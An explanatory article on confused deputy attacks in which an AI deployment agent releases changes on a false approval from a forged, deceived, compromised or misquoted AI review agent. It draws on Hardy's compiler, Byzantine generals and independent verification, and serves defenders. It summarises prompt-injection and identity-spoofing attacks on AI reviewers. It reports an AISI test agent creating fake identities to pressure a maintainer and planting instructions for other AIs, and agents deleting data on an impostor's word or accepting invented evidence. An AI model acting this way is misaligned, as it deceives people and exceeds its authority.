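# Confused deputy attacks on deployment agents that trust a compromised review agent

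## What the attack is and where the idea comes from

Suppose a software team lets AI agents release changes to its live systems, called production. A contributor proposes a change, C. A review agent, R, examines C and approves or refuses it. A deployment agent, D, holds the production credentials, which are the keys and tokens that the live systems accept as proof of permission. D releases C when R sends "approved".

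In a confused deputy attack on a deployment agent that trusts a review agent, an attacker with no right to change production gives the deployment agent a false approval. The attacker can forge the approval, reuse an old one, trick the review agent into issuing one, or issue one through a review agent they control. The deployment agent then uses its own legitimate credentials to make the change the attacker wants.

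The attacker doesn't need to steal D's credentials, and D never exceeds its permissions, so an access log would show an authorised agent doing the kind of thing the team set it up to do. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), an analysis of security gaps in multi-agent systems, summarises the problem as "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." The "deputy" is a program that acts for other parties while holding authority of its own, and it is "confused" about whose authority it should be using.

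### Hardy's compiler

The idea is decades older than AI agents. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy told what he called a nearly true story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold customers time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run, in a system directory named SYSX. A customer who ran the compiler could name a file to receive optional debugging output. Tymshare's staff also wanted statistics on which language features people used, so they had the compiler write these to a file in SYSX whose name they built into the compiler's code. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write files in its home directory.

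The company's billing file was in SYSX too. A customer learned its name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler requested that the operating system open the file for writing, and the operating system did so because the compiler held a home files license. The debugging output overwrote the billing records, and Tymshare lost them. Hardy does not report whether the customer meant any harm, but the mechanism is the same either way.

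Hardy considers the likely repairs and finds a problem with each. Rejecting any file in another directory would have blocked customers who had good reasons to send output there. Rejecting files in SYSX would not have worked either, because the directory did not yet have that name when the programmers wrote this code, and somebody with proper access to SYSX might legitimately want output there. Rejecting only the billing file would have left other sensitive files in SYSX unprotected, and the staff would have had to revise the compiler each time they added one. On Hardy's account, the code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written and became wrong when somebody granted the compiler its license. Noticing this would have required examining every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

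Hardy's diagnosis is that the compiler "serves two masters", because it ran with authority from both its license and the customer who ran it. It needed the license for the statistics and the customer's authority for the debugging output, but when it asked the operating system to open a file, it could not specify which authority it meant to use. The operating system opened the file if either authority covered it.

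Tymshare first added a system call that let a program "switch hats", so that the compiler could ask for a file on the customer's authority. A request for the billing file would then have failed. But some applications soon needed more than two hats, and the system had forms of authority unrelated to files. Meanwhile, the rules for opening a file had grown until stating them in full took fourteen "ands" and "ors". Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that names a resource and carries the right to use it.

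The home files license is an example of what the security literature calls ambient authority, which is permission that a program holds at all times, whoever it is acting for. The program only has to name a resource and an operation, and the system decides based on which program makes the request, regardless of where the request originated. D's production credentials work the same way. They give D access to production whether it is releasing a reviewed change or one from an attacker.

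The Tymshare case differs in one way: the customer used the compiler directly, with no check on the request, whereas the team that runs the deployment agent (D) has added a review agent (R) to check requests. An attacker who can produce a false approval can use that review step to get a malicious request through, and if D relies only on R's approval, D won't stop it.

### When the deputy is a language model

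Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, find three differences between Hardy's case and the agent case.

The agent's decisions are probabilistic and depend on everything in its prompt, so its output varies with the wording around a request and can vary between two runs on the same wording. Tymshare's compiler treated a given file name the same way on every run, and a programmer could read the code to work out what it would do. If a model decides whether an approval is good enough, a programmer can't look up the rule in the code, and passing a test gives evidence about how often the model fails but doesn't guarantee that it won't.

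Authority also has more holders in the agent case than in Hardy's, where one program on one machine held authority from two sources. With agents, authority passes through people, the organisation operating the agents, the software that hosts them, subordinate agents and outside services. For change C, that includes at least the contributor's right to propose, the team's rule about who may approve, R's right to issue approvals and the grant of credentials to D. Of these, the production server receives evidence only of the grant to D.

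Finally, the harmful request arrives as ordinary text inside a document, an email or the output of a tool, whereas the Tymshare customer had to type a file name into the place meant for file names. Surapani and colleagues give an example in which a user authorises an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains a request for a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, but does not pass on the restriction that the task was read-only. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays. It can establish who the caller is (authentication). Deciding whether the caller may make this payment (authorisation) would require knowing that a stranger's email started the sequence, and the service never receives that information.

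The stranger's email is a prompt injection, which is text placed in material a model reads that the model then treats as an instruction or a fact. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025), David C describes a recruitment system that scores CVs and reads one with hidden text telling it to approve the candidate. He traces the weakness to how language models work. A database can keep commands and data apart so that no input can become a command, but a language model predicts what comes next in a single run of text, with no built-in boundary between the developer's instructions and a stranger's document. Developers can lower an attack's success rate by marking the document as data or training the model to give it less weight, but neither measure creates that boundary.

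David C therefore suggests regarding a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". He argues that programmers can fix a classical confused deputy, but with a language model they can only reduce the risk and limit the damage. He bases this argument on the design of current models and reports no experiment to support it. The argument also covers only the model itself. The same article recommends surrounding the model with ordinary, rule-based safeguards, which behave the same way whatever text the model has read, so a confusable model does not necessarily make the whole system unfixable.

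*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Gradient Institute prepared for an Australian government department, describes a further weakness that arises when the request comes from another agent. An agent without a permission asks an agent that has it, and the second agent takes the request as sanctioned. Reid and colleagues note that people and conventional programs can make the same mistake, but they consider language models especially prone to it because developers do not generally train them to question the authority of whoever is prompting them. They conclude that no agent should take upstream output as proof of authorisation. The arrangement of C, R and D breaks this principle by design, because D takes R's output as its authorisation.

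### A formal definition

Papers on agents define the term differently. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) stays close to Hardy's usage, in which a less-privileged component causes a more-privileged one to misuse authority that it legitimately holds. The paper applies this to a chain of four agents: a supervisor, a researcher, a validator and an executor. The validator corresponds to R and the executor to D. *Delegation Without Trust* uses the term only for an agent manipulated through injected content, and lists a compromised subordinate agent as a separate threat. Under that scheme, an attack through a hijacked R fits both categories.

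Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, offer the most exact version. They represent a system's permissions as a set of pairs, each pair recording that one party may access another. Call the set P. A confused deputy attack occurs when

- (user, target) is not in P, so the user has no right to the target;
- (agent, target) is in P, so the agent does have that right;
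- the agent acts on the target for the user.

In one example, an employee asks an assistant to show everybody's salary. The employee isn't allowed to open the personnel database, but the assistant has access for administrative work and runs the query. It should have used the employee's permissions instead of its own.

In the release pipeline, the contributor is the user in the definition, the deployment agent is the agent and production is the target. The contributor has no right to change production, but the deployment agent does, and it releases the change. If the attacker works through the review agent instead, the review agent takes the contributor's place as the user, since it needs no access to production to do its job of issuing approvals.

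Applied this literally, however, the definition also covers every honest release, because a well-meaning contributor has no right to change production either. D exists to make those changes on the contributor's behalf. The salary assistant could drop to the employee's permissions and refuse the request without any loss to the organisation, but D would never release anything if it dropped to the contributor's permissions.

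The definition therefore needs a condition to fit. The contributor has no general right to production, but does have a right to see C released if a sound review of C ended in approval. An attack is then a release in which D acts as if that condition held when it did not, because nobody reviewed C, the approval belonged to another change, or the attacker had compromised the reviewer. The first two lines of the definition are matters of record that D could look up. But the review happened elsewhere, and D's only evidence that it was sound is the approval.

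In Siu and colleagues' framework, whether an action is secure depends on its context: who has authenticated, what the authorised objective is, what has happened so far and who may access what. The same instruction to delete file 13 can be routine cleaning or sabotage. Likewise, releasing C is the same call to the same server in both cases.

They define indirect prompt injection, which arrives in outside material, separately. It requires a command from an unauthenticated source and a resulting action that fails to serve the user's objective. A recipe website that leads a cooking assistant to set the oven to 350°F meets only the first requirement, so it is not an attack. An email that makes a summarising assistant send out the customer list meets both. An attack on the pipeline can contain an injection followed by a confused deputy. The injection is text inside C that misleads R into approving.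 D then receives the approval from R, which has authenticated correctly, and becomes the confused deputy.

### What deployment agents do in 2026

In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) survey agents that help run networks and cloud services, and sort them into levels. At the lowest level, agents only search and summarise. At higher levels they recommend what to investigate, then draft configuration changes and run checks on them. At the highest level an agent submits changes continuously and verifies the results itself. The survey's running example is an on-call incident in which a service slows down after a routine release. The agent looks up recent changes, queries logs and measurements, and proposes a remedy such as switching off the new feature. Any change to the live system must then pass policy checks and a gradual rollout. Bilal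 and colleagues find the evidence fairly strong for reading and diagnosis, but much less complete for agents that make changes, such as D.

Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside software. A growing share of these tools perform actions.

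Anthropic's *CI/CD integration and deployment*, a guide to using its Claude models in release pipelines, describes an example deployment agent for an insurer's customer portal. The agent has tools to release a version, get the server error rate for the five minutes after a release, and roll back to the previous version. On staging, the rehearsal copy of the live system, the agent releases the new version, checks the error rate and rolls back if any part of the service fails on more than 1% of requests.

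The guide sets up a separate server and access token for each environment. An access token is a string that a program sends with a request to show that it has permission. Many are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. A server that receives one cannot tell the intended agent from a compromised one, as Surapani and colleagues note about fixed keys, the simplest kind. In Anthropic's example, the staging job carries only the staging token, so the production server refuses its requests.

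The guide is stricter for production, where the agent prepares the release but a named release manager has to authorise it through a change ticket. Microsoft (2026) likewise has a person review changes at the pull request, when a contributor asks to merge them into the shared code. In both accounts a person holds R's position in the example. But Anthropic's staging rule treats an approved merge as enough to release from the main branch. A team that let a review agent approve merges and then applied the staging rule to production would have built the arrangement of C, R and D.

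Help Net Security's *When your AI assistant has the keys to production* observes that operations agents have legitimate access to deployment pipelines and network controllers, while tickets, written procedures, chat transcripts and log entries shape their decisions. Attackers can influence all of those texts. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, lists privilege first among the risks. According to TechInformed, it also describes a confused deputy scenario.

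An approval reaches D as data, and engineers have long used digests and digital signatures to protect data in transit. A digest is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file or a request. Changing any part of the original changes the digest, so matching digests are good evidence that two copies are identical. A digital signature is a value that the sender computes from a message, usually from its digest, with a private key that only the sender should hold. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key produced the signature and that nobody has altered the message since. If R signs its approvals, D can check which key signed a message and that the text is intact, but the signature does not record how R reached its decision.

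## How a false approval reaches production

When the pipeline works as intended, change C moves through it in four steps. The contributor opens a pull request. R reads the new code and the text around it, then decides whether to approve the change. R records its decision where D can find it, such as in a pull request comment, a database or a message queue. In larger systems, a coordinating agent reads the decision there and passes it on. Finally, D matches the approval to a change, fetches the files and uses its own credentials to send them to the production server.

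The approval can become false at any of these steps. The table sorts false approvals by where the falsehood enters.

| False approval | What D receives | What is false about it | Whom the attacker compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged | A message that looks like R's | R never issued it | Nobody: the attacker only has to write where D reads |
| From a compromised reviewer | A message from R's own account, with R's valid signature if R signs | The attacker made the decision | R: its process, its memory or its signing key |
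| From a deceived reviewer | R's genuine approval of C | R relied on something untrue, or followed an instruction from the attacker | Nobody: R works normally, but the attacker wrote part of what it read |
| Reused | R's genuine approval, from a sound review | It belongs to another change, version, environment or time | Often nobody: the pipeline pairs the approval with the wrong change |
| Stripped of its limits | A summary or forwarded copy of R's approval | R's conditions are missing | The agent in between, or nobody if that agent made an honest mistake |

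Of the five cases in the table, only a compromised reviewer requires the attacker to take over part of the pipeline. In the other four, the attacker can succeed by writing text that an agent will read or by exploiting how the pipeline handles approvals. Securing R's servers and keys therefore addresses only one of the five cases.

### Forged approvals

An attacker can forge an approval if the deployment agent recognises approvals by their content or location without checking who wrote them. If the review agent posts its decisions as comments and the deployment agent looks for a comment containing an approval, anyone who can comment can approve a deployment. A shared folder or message queue has the same weakness when several agents can write to it.

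The security company StepSecurity documented a real attack that used this kind of gap in an automated GitHub job with no AI reviewer. The job raised a project's version number when a comment on a pull request contained a certain command, but it did not check who had written the comment. An outsider's comment started the job, which then ran a script the outsider had altered. GitHub recorded that step as a success, and the run failed only later, when the job hit an authentication problem while trying to save its changes.

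The job accepted the outsider's comment as authorisation because of the words in it, even though the comment was a command that nobody had presented as an approval. A deployment agent that searches a comment thread for R's decision would make the same mistake. Using a language model as D may make this worse, because a model may accept any text that reads like an approval, whereas a forger has to match the format a conventional program expects exactly.

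### Compromised reviewers

A review agent opens files from people the team may not know, which makes the machine it runs on an attractive target. *How We Exploited CodeRabbit* (Amiet, 2025) describes how researchers ran their own code on the production servers of CodeRabbit, an AI code review service. They obtained its access tokens and other secrets, and read and write access to a million code repositories, including private ones. According to BeyondMachines' *CodeRabbit patches remote code execution flaw exposing repositories*, the flaw was in a code-checking tool that CodeRabbit ran during reviews, which processed configuration files from the pull request. CodeRabbit has fixed the flaw.

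A second AI review service, Qodo, had a similar problem. In *How We Exploited Qodo*, Amiet (2026) reports obtaining a key with administrator permissions over the company's cloud account and running code on the server behind its GitHub app. An attacker could have used this to gain write access to customers' repositories.

Both cases are researchers' demonstrations, and Amiet is concerned more with access to code and secrets than with approvals. But someone who can run code on a reviewer's server can also send whatever the reviewer can send. If customers let that reviewer approve merges, the attacker can approve them too. Write access, which a reviewer doesn't need to judge code, makes things worse because the attacker can then both alter the code and approve the change.

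Taking over R's process is the most complete form of compromise. If R keeps notes between tasks, an attacker can instead plant a false one, such as a claim that the team has already cleared a certain type of change. That note can affect every later review in which R consults it, even if the attacker has no further access.

An attacker who steals R's signing key can sign approvals on their own computer while R continues to review normally. These approvals have no matching review in R's log, whereas a hijacked R can produce a review record that looks like any other.

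### Deceived reviewers

R can run as its developers built it and still approve a change it should reject, because contributors write much of what it reads. Microsoft notes that AI reviewers on GitHub can read a pull request's title, description and comments as well as the code. An attacker can use any of these to give R false information or instructions.

Researchers at the security company Manifold Security gave a malicious change the identity of a trusted developer, and a reviewer built on Anthropic's Claude approved it, as SC Media's *AI code reviewer fooled by spoofed developer identity* reports. They could fake the identity because Git, the program that most software teams use to track changes, does not verify the author name and email address supplied with each change. The test workflow had a rule to approve requests from "recognized industry legends" automatically, so the result is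 better evidence against that rule than against Claude's ability to find malicious code. The Register's *Git identity spoof fools Claude into giving bad code the nod* (2026) reports more broadly that Claude examined changes less rigorously when they seemed to come from an established maintainer. If so, a team could have this problem without such a rule.

eSecurity Planet's *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* describes how researchers also used injected instructions against an agent in Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for managing code and releases. The attacker's text steered an AI agent that had a reviewer's permissions. The agent opened a pipeline in a project the attacker couldn't access, retrieved confidential pages from that project's wiki and posted their contents to the attacker's pull request. Microsoft already had a defence called spotlighting, which marks untrusted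 content to help models distinguish it from instructions, but had not applied it consistently across the software that connects agents to Azure DevOps. The agent leaked information and did not approve anything, but the attack shows that a contributor's text can determine how an agent uses a reviewer's authority, which includes approving changes.

The attacker may not need an approval. Microsoft points out that the machine running an AI reviewer may also receive cloud credentials and tokens for publishing software. This setup gives the review agent the deployment agent's powers as well as its own, so an attacker who steers it may be able to reach production directly.

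AI agents may also try to deceive the people who review code. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government, saw this during a cybersecurity exercise in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an agent, running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, that tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project to complete its task. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The agent researched the project's maintainers and created fake identities to pressure one of them into approving the code. One was a second account posing as another person who endorsed the change, according to a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes. The maintainer refused. The agent also tried to plant instructions where it reasoned that other AI systems might read and follow them.

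AISI gave the agents open internet access and switched off some of the safety filters that normally accompany these models. It found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. The results show that an agent can think of faking support for its own change without a person suggesting it, but they don't estimate how often agents take unsanctioned actions in ordinary use.

Whether a fake endorsement is deception or forgery depends on the project's rules. In AISI's case, the maintainer had the final say, so the fake accounts could only try to persuade. If D released any change endorsed by a second account, the fake endorsement would be a forged approval, and the attacker would not have to persuade anyone.

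Some bad approvals result from mistakes rather than deception. The Canadian company Coinkite used AI tools to review the software inside its Coldcard bitcoin wallets, and the tools missed a serious flaw in how two components interacted. Attackers later used the flaw to steal more than $100 million in bitcoin, according to OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Review Fails to Detect Vulnerability, Enabling $100 Million Bitcoin Theft* (2026). The approval was mistaken but not false, since nobody had tampered with the review or lied to the reviewer. The two problems need different remedies, because a team can protect R's keys and messages perfectly and still release a flaw that R missed. D cannot tell a mistaken approval from one obtained by deception, since both arrive as genuine messages from R.

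### Reused approvals

R's approval permits specific files to go to a specific environment at the time it is given. The approval becomes false when D applies it to a different deployment. R may have approved an earlier version of C, or C for staging only, or another contributor's change with a similar name. The contributor may also alter the files after R has approved them. In all of these cases, R has done its job and the message is genuine.

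The risk is greatest when an approval does not identify exactly which change it covers. Suppose R's message contains only "customer portal update approved". D or another component then has to work out which update R meant, and anyone who can influence that step can attach R's approval to their own change.

Time can have the same effect. In March, R might correctly approve returning the portal to version 7. By June, engineers may have found a serious security flaw in that version. R's signature on the March approval remains valid, so if D still accepts the approval, an attacker can use it to put the flaw back into production.

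R, or the team, may also withdraw an approval while D is partway through a release. Reid and colleagues argue that in long chains of delegation a withdrawn permission has to interrupt an agent mid-task, so a single check at the start is not enough. They advise agents to check again at every privileged action, especially after a handoff, a delay, a retry or a change of context. At those points D can also easily use an approval for a different change from the one it was given for. For example, if a release fails and D tries again an hour later, it may fetch newer files while relying on the same approval.

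### Approvals that lose their limits

R may attach conditions to a decision. It might approve C for staging only, or for production once a backup has finished. It might also note that it checked the code but not the database scripts. A coordinating agent that reports this to D as "C approved" drops the conditions and caveats that made the approval safe. The read-only restriction disappeared in the same way in the invoice example from Surapani and colleagues.

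The coordinating agent can drop a condition from R's approval without being attacked, because a condition that takes up half a sentence in a long review is easy to leave out of a summary. The omission helps an attacker whenever R would approve a harmful change only under a condition that prevents the harm. The attacker could also compromise the coordinating agent and make it drop conditions on purpose, and D would receive the same short message in either case.

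An intermediary agent can also create evidence for something that never happened. Reid and colleagues describe an episode from mid-2025 in the AI Village, an experiment in which AI agents had their own computers and email accounts and shared a group chat and file system. One agent, running OpenAI's o3 model, invented a contact list of 93 people and asked a second agent to look it up. The second agent created an empty file named as if it were an export of the list, and did not point out that no list existed. Every agent that later came across the file took it as proof that the list was real. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them that it did not exist.

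There was no attacker in the AI Village, and the error wasted time. But a deployment agent that looks for an approval file in a shared folder could make the same error with worse consequences. Such an approval would count as forged because R never issued it, even if the agent that created the file meant no harm.

### What the access log records

However the approval became false, D's call to the production server is valid. The server records who called, what they requested, when, and that the request succeeded, just as it would for a properly approved release. In the Azure DevOps case, eSecurity Planet notes that the activity appeared authorised because the agent used the reviewer's legitimate permissions for every action.

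An investigator can detect some false approvals by comparing D's log with R's. A forged approval has no matching review in R's log, a reused one matches a review of something else, and one that has lost its limits matches an original that still includes them. But D's entry on the production server gives nobody a reason to make the comparison. If the attacker deceived R, the comparison shows no discrepancy, because R did review and approve C. The evidence is then in the material R read, if the team kept a copy.

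AISI's security team received an alert about data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff began looking through the agent's activity within minutes and soon found its pull request. An attacker who works only through the approval process would not set off such an alert.

### How close public incidents come to the full chain

No known public incident matches the full chain, in which a false approval from an AI review agent leads an AI deployment agent to change production. The CodeRabbit, Qodo and Manifold cases concern the review half of the chain, and all three were researchers' work. StepSecurity's case was a real attack on automation with special permissions, but a stranger's comment triggered it and no reviewer was involved.

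In October 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, the largest recent theft to involve a company's own AI tool. Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, gives Binance's account. The attackers held a fake job interview with a Binance engineer and got him to download malware onto his work computer. On 20 October they used that computer to reach an internal AI tool, and through the tool they compromised the machines of two engineers who worked on Binance's wallets. On one machine they found a token that let its holder deploy containers, which are packaged programs ready to run on a server.

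Nine days later, the attackers logged on to the other engineer's computer, deployed a container with the stolen credentials and started a malicious script. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the script acted on the service that signs transfers out of Binance's wallets. Within four minutes, five wallets had sent more than 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP.

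Neither Muncaster nor Constantin describes what permissions the AI tool had or how it helped the attackers reach the two machines, so it is unclear whether the tool used legitimate access of its own. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which suggests that the company thought the old controls were inadequate. If the tool used its own access to reach the machines for the attackers, it was a confused deputy, but there was no review agent upstream of it.

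The deployment token did carry legitimate access, but it belonged to one engineer and the attackers used it from a colleague's computer. This was credential theft, whereas in a confused deputy attack the credential stays with the deputy. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, said the deployment permission was too broad. He also said that every step was familiar and needed no model, except the use of Binance's own AI tool.

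The lack of a complete public case is only weak evidence that the attack is rare. Bilal and colleagues found much less evidence about agents that change live systems than about agents that read and diagnose, so there may have been few deployments of this kind to attack. A successful attack could also go unrecognised, since its access log entry would look normal.

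## Why the deployment agent cannot tell a false approval from a true one

A compromised review agent can send the deployment agent exactly the message that an honest one would send. The deployment agent then cannot detect the compromise from the message, whatever model it runs on, because the message is the same in both cases.

In the first world, R is honest. It examines change 412, finds nothing wrong and sends D the message "Change 412 approved, all tests passed." In the second world, an attacker controls R. Change 412 contains a back door, and R sends D the same message.

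Suppose D decides using only the message. Whether its rule is three lines of code or a leading language model with a long prompt, the input is the same in both worlds, so D releases the change in both or holds it in both. If D releases it, the back door reaches production in the second world. If D holds it, a sound change is blocked in the first world, and a deployment agent that holds every change with a normal-looking approval is useless to the team.

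A language model can decide differently on two runs with the same input, but the probability of release is still the same in both worlds. If D releases 99 of every 100 sound changes that arrive with this message, it also releases 99 of every 100 malicious ones that do.

A more capable model couldn't distinguish a false approval from a true one either, because the message is the same in both cases. It might find the back door by reading the changed files, but D would then be doing a second review rather than relying on the approval alone. Adding a digest of the files to the approval doesn't help either. The digest identifies which files R approved, but a digest of malicious files looks as random as any other.

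Approvals can still be worth having, because most are true if attackers rarely control R. But the team's confidence in an approval has to come from what it knows about R's security, because the message adds nothing to that confidence. If attackers control R 1% of the time, and R sends approvals equally often whoever controls it, then 1% of the approvals D receives come from an attacker.

### What the argument assumes

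The argument assumes that a compromised R can produce everything an honest R can, including an approval with the same wording and format, from the same account and, if R signs its approvals, with a valid signature. This is realistic for an attacker who can run code on R's server, as researchers did with CodeRabbit. *Delegation Without Trust* uses a similar assumption to judge a whole system, requiring that an agent be unable to exceed its delegated authority even if an attacker controls all of its model's output.

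Many attackers have less control than this, and the assumption fails if D checks for something they can't produce. An attacker without R's signing key can't put R's signature on a forged approval. An attacker who plants text in C may persuade R to approve C without controlling what else R writes, so R's explanation might mention the planted text.

The assumption also fails if the approval has to include something R never controls, such as a test result signed by the server that ran the tests. A compromised R can write "all tests passed", but it can't make an uncompromised test server sign a pass for a test that failed.

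### The same problem among generals

In distributed computing, the study of programs that cooperate by exchanging messages, indistinguishability arguments like this one are a standard way to prove that a task is impossible. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) explains the principle using a model in which each program's next action depends only on its own state and the messages that reach it. If a program starts in the same state and receives the same messages in two histories, it acts the same way in both, even if the histories differ elsewhere.

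*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) uses this reasoning in a puzzle about an army. A commander sends an order to several lieutenants, who can also message each other. Any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent.

With one commander and two lieutenants, a single traitor makes it impossible to guarantee both that loyal lieutenants obey a loyal commander and that they act alike. Suppose the commander is loyal and orders an attack, but Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat. Now suppose the commander is the traitor. He orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat, and Lieutenant 2 reports this truthfully. Lieutenant 1 receives the same two messages in both cases. He has to attack in the first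 case, because the commander is loyal, so he also attacks in the second. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 has to retreat whenever the commander orders him to, so the two loyal lieutenants act differently in the second case. For larger armies, Lamport and colleagues show that a solution exists only if more than two-thirds of the generals are loyal.

These results apply to what they call oral messages, whose contents the sender completely controls. They then consider signed messages, assuming that nobody can forge a loyal general's signature or alter his messages undetected. The lieutenants can now show each other the signed orders they received. If the commander signed "attack" for one and "retreat" for the other, the two orders prove that he is a traitor. Signatures make the problem solvable for any number of traitors.

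Signatures similarly help D. They guard against forgery and alteration, and they can also expose a compromised R that contradicts itself, for example by sending D an approval for a change and sending the team's audit log a refusal for the same change.

However, a traitor who tells everybody the same lie doesn't contradict himself. If a treacherous commander signs the same disastrous order for every lieutenant, all the loyal ones obey it. This satisfies both of the puzzle's requirements, because they require agreement but don't require a traitor's order to be a good one. Similarly, a compromised R doesn't contradict itself if it signs the same false approval for D and the audit log.

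Lamport and colleagues recognise the same limit when they apply their solution to computer hardware. The solution can make every processor use the same reading from a faulty sensor, but it can't make the reading correct. For important readings, they recommend several separate sensors, such as multiple radars in a missile defence system.

### Asking the reviewer again

D could ask R to confirm the approval, explain it or describe the tests it ran, but each answer would be another message from R. If a compromised R can answer every question as an honest R would, D sees the same conversation in both worlds, and the argument about a single message also applies to the whole conversation.

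Asking R again can help when R is honest. If somebody forged an approval and D contacts R over a channel the forger can't use, R will reply that it never issued the approval. R can also specify which version it approved or restore a condition that a coordinating agent left out. Asking again is less likely to help if the attacker deceived R, because R may reread the same misleading text and approve the change again.

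AI agents have made this mistake in practice. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week exercise in which twenty AI researchers tried to find weaknesses in a group of agents. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account and access to the chat service Discord, and ran on either Claude Opus 4.6 or the open-weight model Kimi K2.5. The researchers looked for failures that can occur and did not estimate how often they do.

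In one test, a researcher emailed two agents, Doug and Mira, pretending to be their owner, Andy, and claimed that an impostor had taken over Andy's email and Discord accounts. Both agents correctly rejected the claim, but to confirm this they asked Andy's Discord account. It replied "I am still me, your creator", and they took this as proof. An impostor using the account could have given the same reply, so the check could not establish whether the email was true.

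The researcher then offered other ways to prove his identity. Doug refused, reasoning that the person making the claim controlled those methods and shouldn't get to define what counts as proof. The objection was sound, but it applied equally to the Discord account, and Doug did not raise it there.

The agents also took encouragement from each other's answers, and one called their agreement "good redundancy". But both relied on the same Discord account, so an impostor using it would have fooled both. Two deployment agents that each ask R about a change would have the same problem.

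In another case, a researcher asked Ash, an agent that belonged to someone else, to delete an email containing a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting an email, so it suggested resetting its whole email account. Before taking this destructive step, it asked for a second confirmation, but it asked the same researcher, whose authority was in question. She approved again, and Ash wiped its local email setup without asking its owner. The email was still on the provider's server.

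### Why a suspicious tone is not a reliable sign

D could hold any change whose approval sounds strange, which would catch some careless attackers. Mira rejected the false email partly because it was urgent and appealed to authority. In other tests by Shapira and colleagues, an agent refused crude attacks that used encoded instructions or fake administrator tags.

An attacker who controls the review agent chooses the wording of a false approval and may be able to copy the agent's past approvals word for word. An uncompromised review agent may also sometimes write something hurried or odd. If the deployment agent becomes stricter about tone, it will hold more sound changes, while a careful attacker can write in the usual style.

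A familiar tone can also make an agent less careful. One researcher changed his Discord display name to "Chris", the name of Ash's owner. In a channel where Ash already knew the researcher, it noticed that his permanent user ID had not changed and refused his requests. He then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier exchange and accepted him as its owner based mainly on his display name and conversational tone. Ash deleted its memory and configuration files on his instructions, and he was able to reassign administrative access. Checking his user ID would have exposed him again, because he couldn't copy Chris's, but Ash didn't check it. That check would not have helped against somebody who had taken over Chris's real account.

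Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, measured how often language models catch an attack when the attacker writes the description of the request. They asked 15 current models to approve or refuse 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests. In one condition, the model saw only the requesting agent's description of what it was about to do. In another, the model saw a card that separate, trusted software had produced from the actual request. The models refused 30% of the attacks when they saw the description and 98% when they saw the card.

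In one attack, a user asked an agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent added a hidden copy to an attacker's address. All 15 models approved the email when they were shown the agent's description, which did not mention the copy, but all 15 refused when they were shown the card, which listed both recipients.

The best model caught only 52% of the attacks from their descriptions. Results depended heavily on whether the description revealed the attack. Models caught 96% of attacks that used lookalike web addresses, because the description repeated the suspicious address, but none of those in which the agent described a different action from the one it was requesting. In one pair, an attack and a harmless request had identical descriptions, so no model could have told them apart.

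Kodathala and colleagues designed these attacks for the experiment, so the 30% figure depends on the mix they chose and isn't an estimate for real attacks. Models given the card also refused 16% of the harmless requests, mostly because of placeholder text in the test materials. Still, the same models did far better when their information came from a source the attacker didn't control. D is in a similar position to a model given only the description, because D's only information about the review is what R wrote.

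Suspicious wording can also disappear before a message reaches D. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) studies agents that save notes for later use. An agent may read an attacker's instruction on a web page and save it in its own words, so that the note later looks like the agent's own. Louck built a small formal model of this process and used a program to check every state the model could reach. In that model, any safeguard that judged notes by their content could let an attacker's instruction through. The model covers memory, not approvals, but a coordinating agent that summarises R's message for D can remove suspicious wording in the same way.

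### What counts as independent verification

The deployment agent needs independent verification, which means checking a change against evidence that the review agent cannot control. For a given change, this evidence is the same whether the review agent is honest or controlled by an attacker.

D can check R's claim that the tests passed by fetching the result directly from the test server, provided R can't alter the server's records. R's own statement is not enough, however detailed it is. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) builds a protocol for messages between agents on this principle. A separate service logs each agent's actions, and the agent can't write to that log. When an agent makes a claim about what happened, the receiver treats it as proven only if a record made by another party supports it.

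Ghosh tested the protocol on 926 messages, of which 712 contained lies. A receiver using it accepted 10 of the lies, whereas one that took the sender's word accepted all 712. In all ten cases the sender cited a genuine but outdated test pass. Somebody had since changed the code, and the tests now failed. The sender could mislead the receiver without forging anything because it could choose which records to attach. R would have the same power if D relied on R to supply the evidence, so D should look up the latest result itself.

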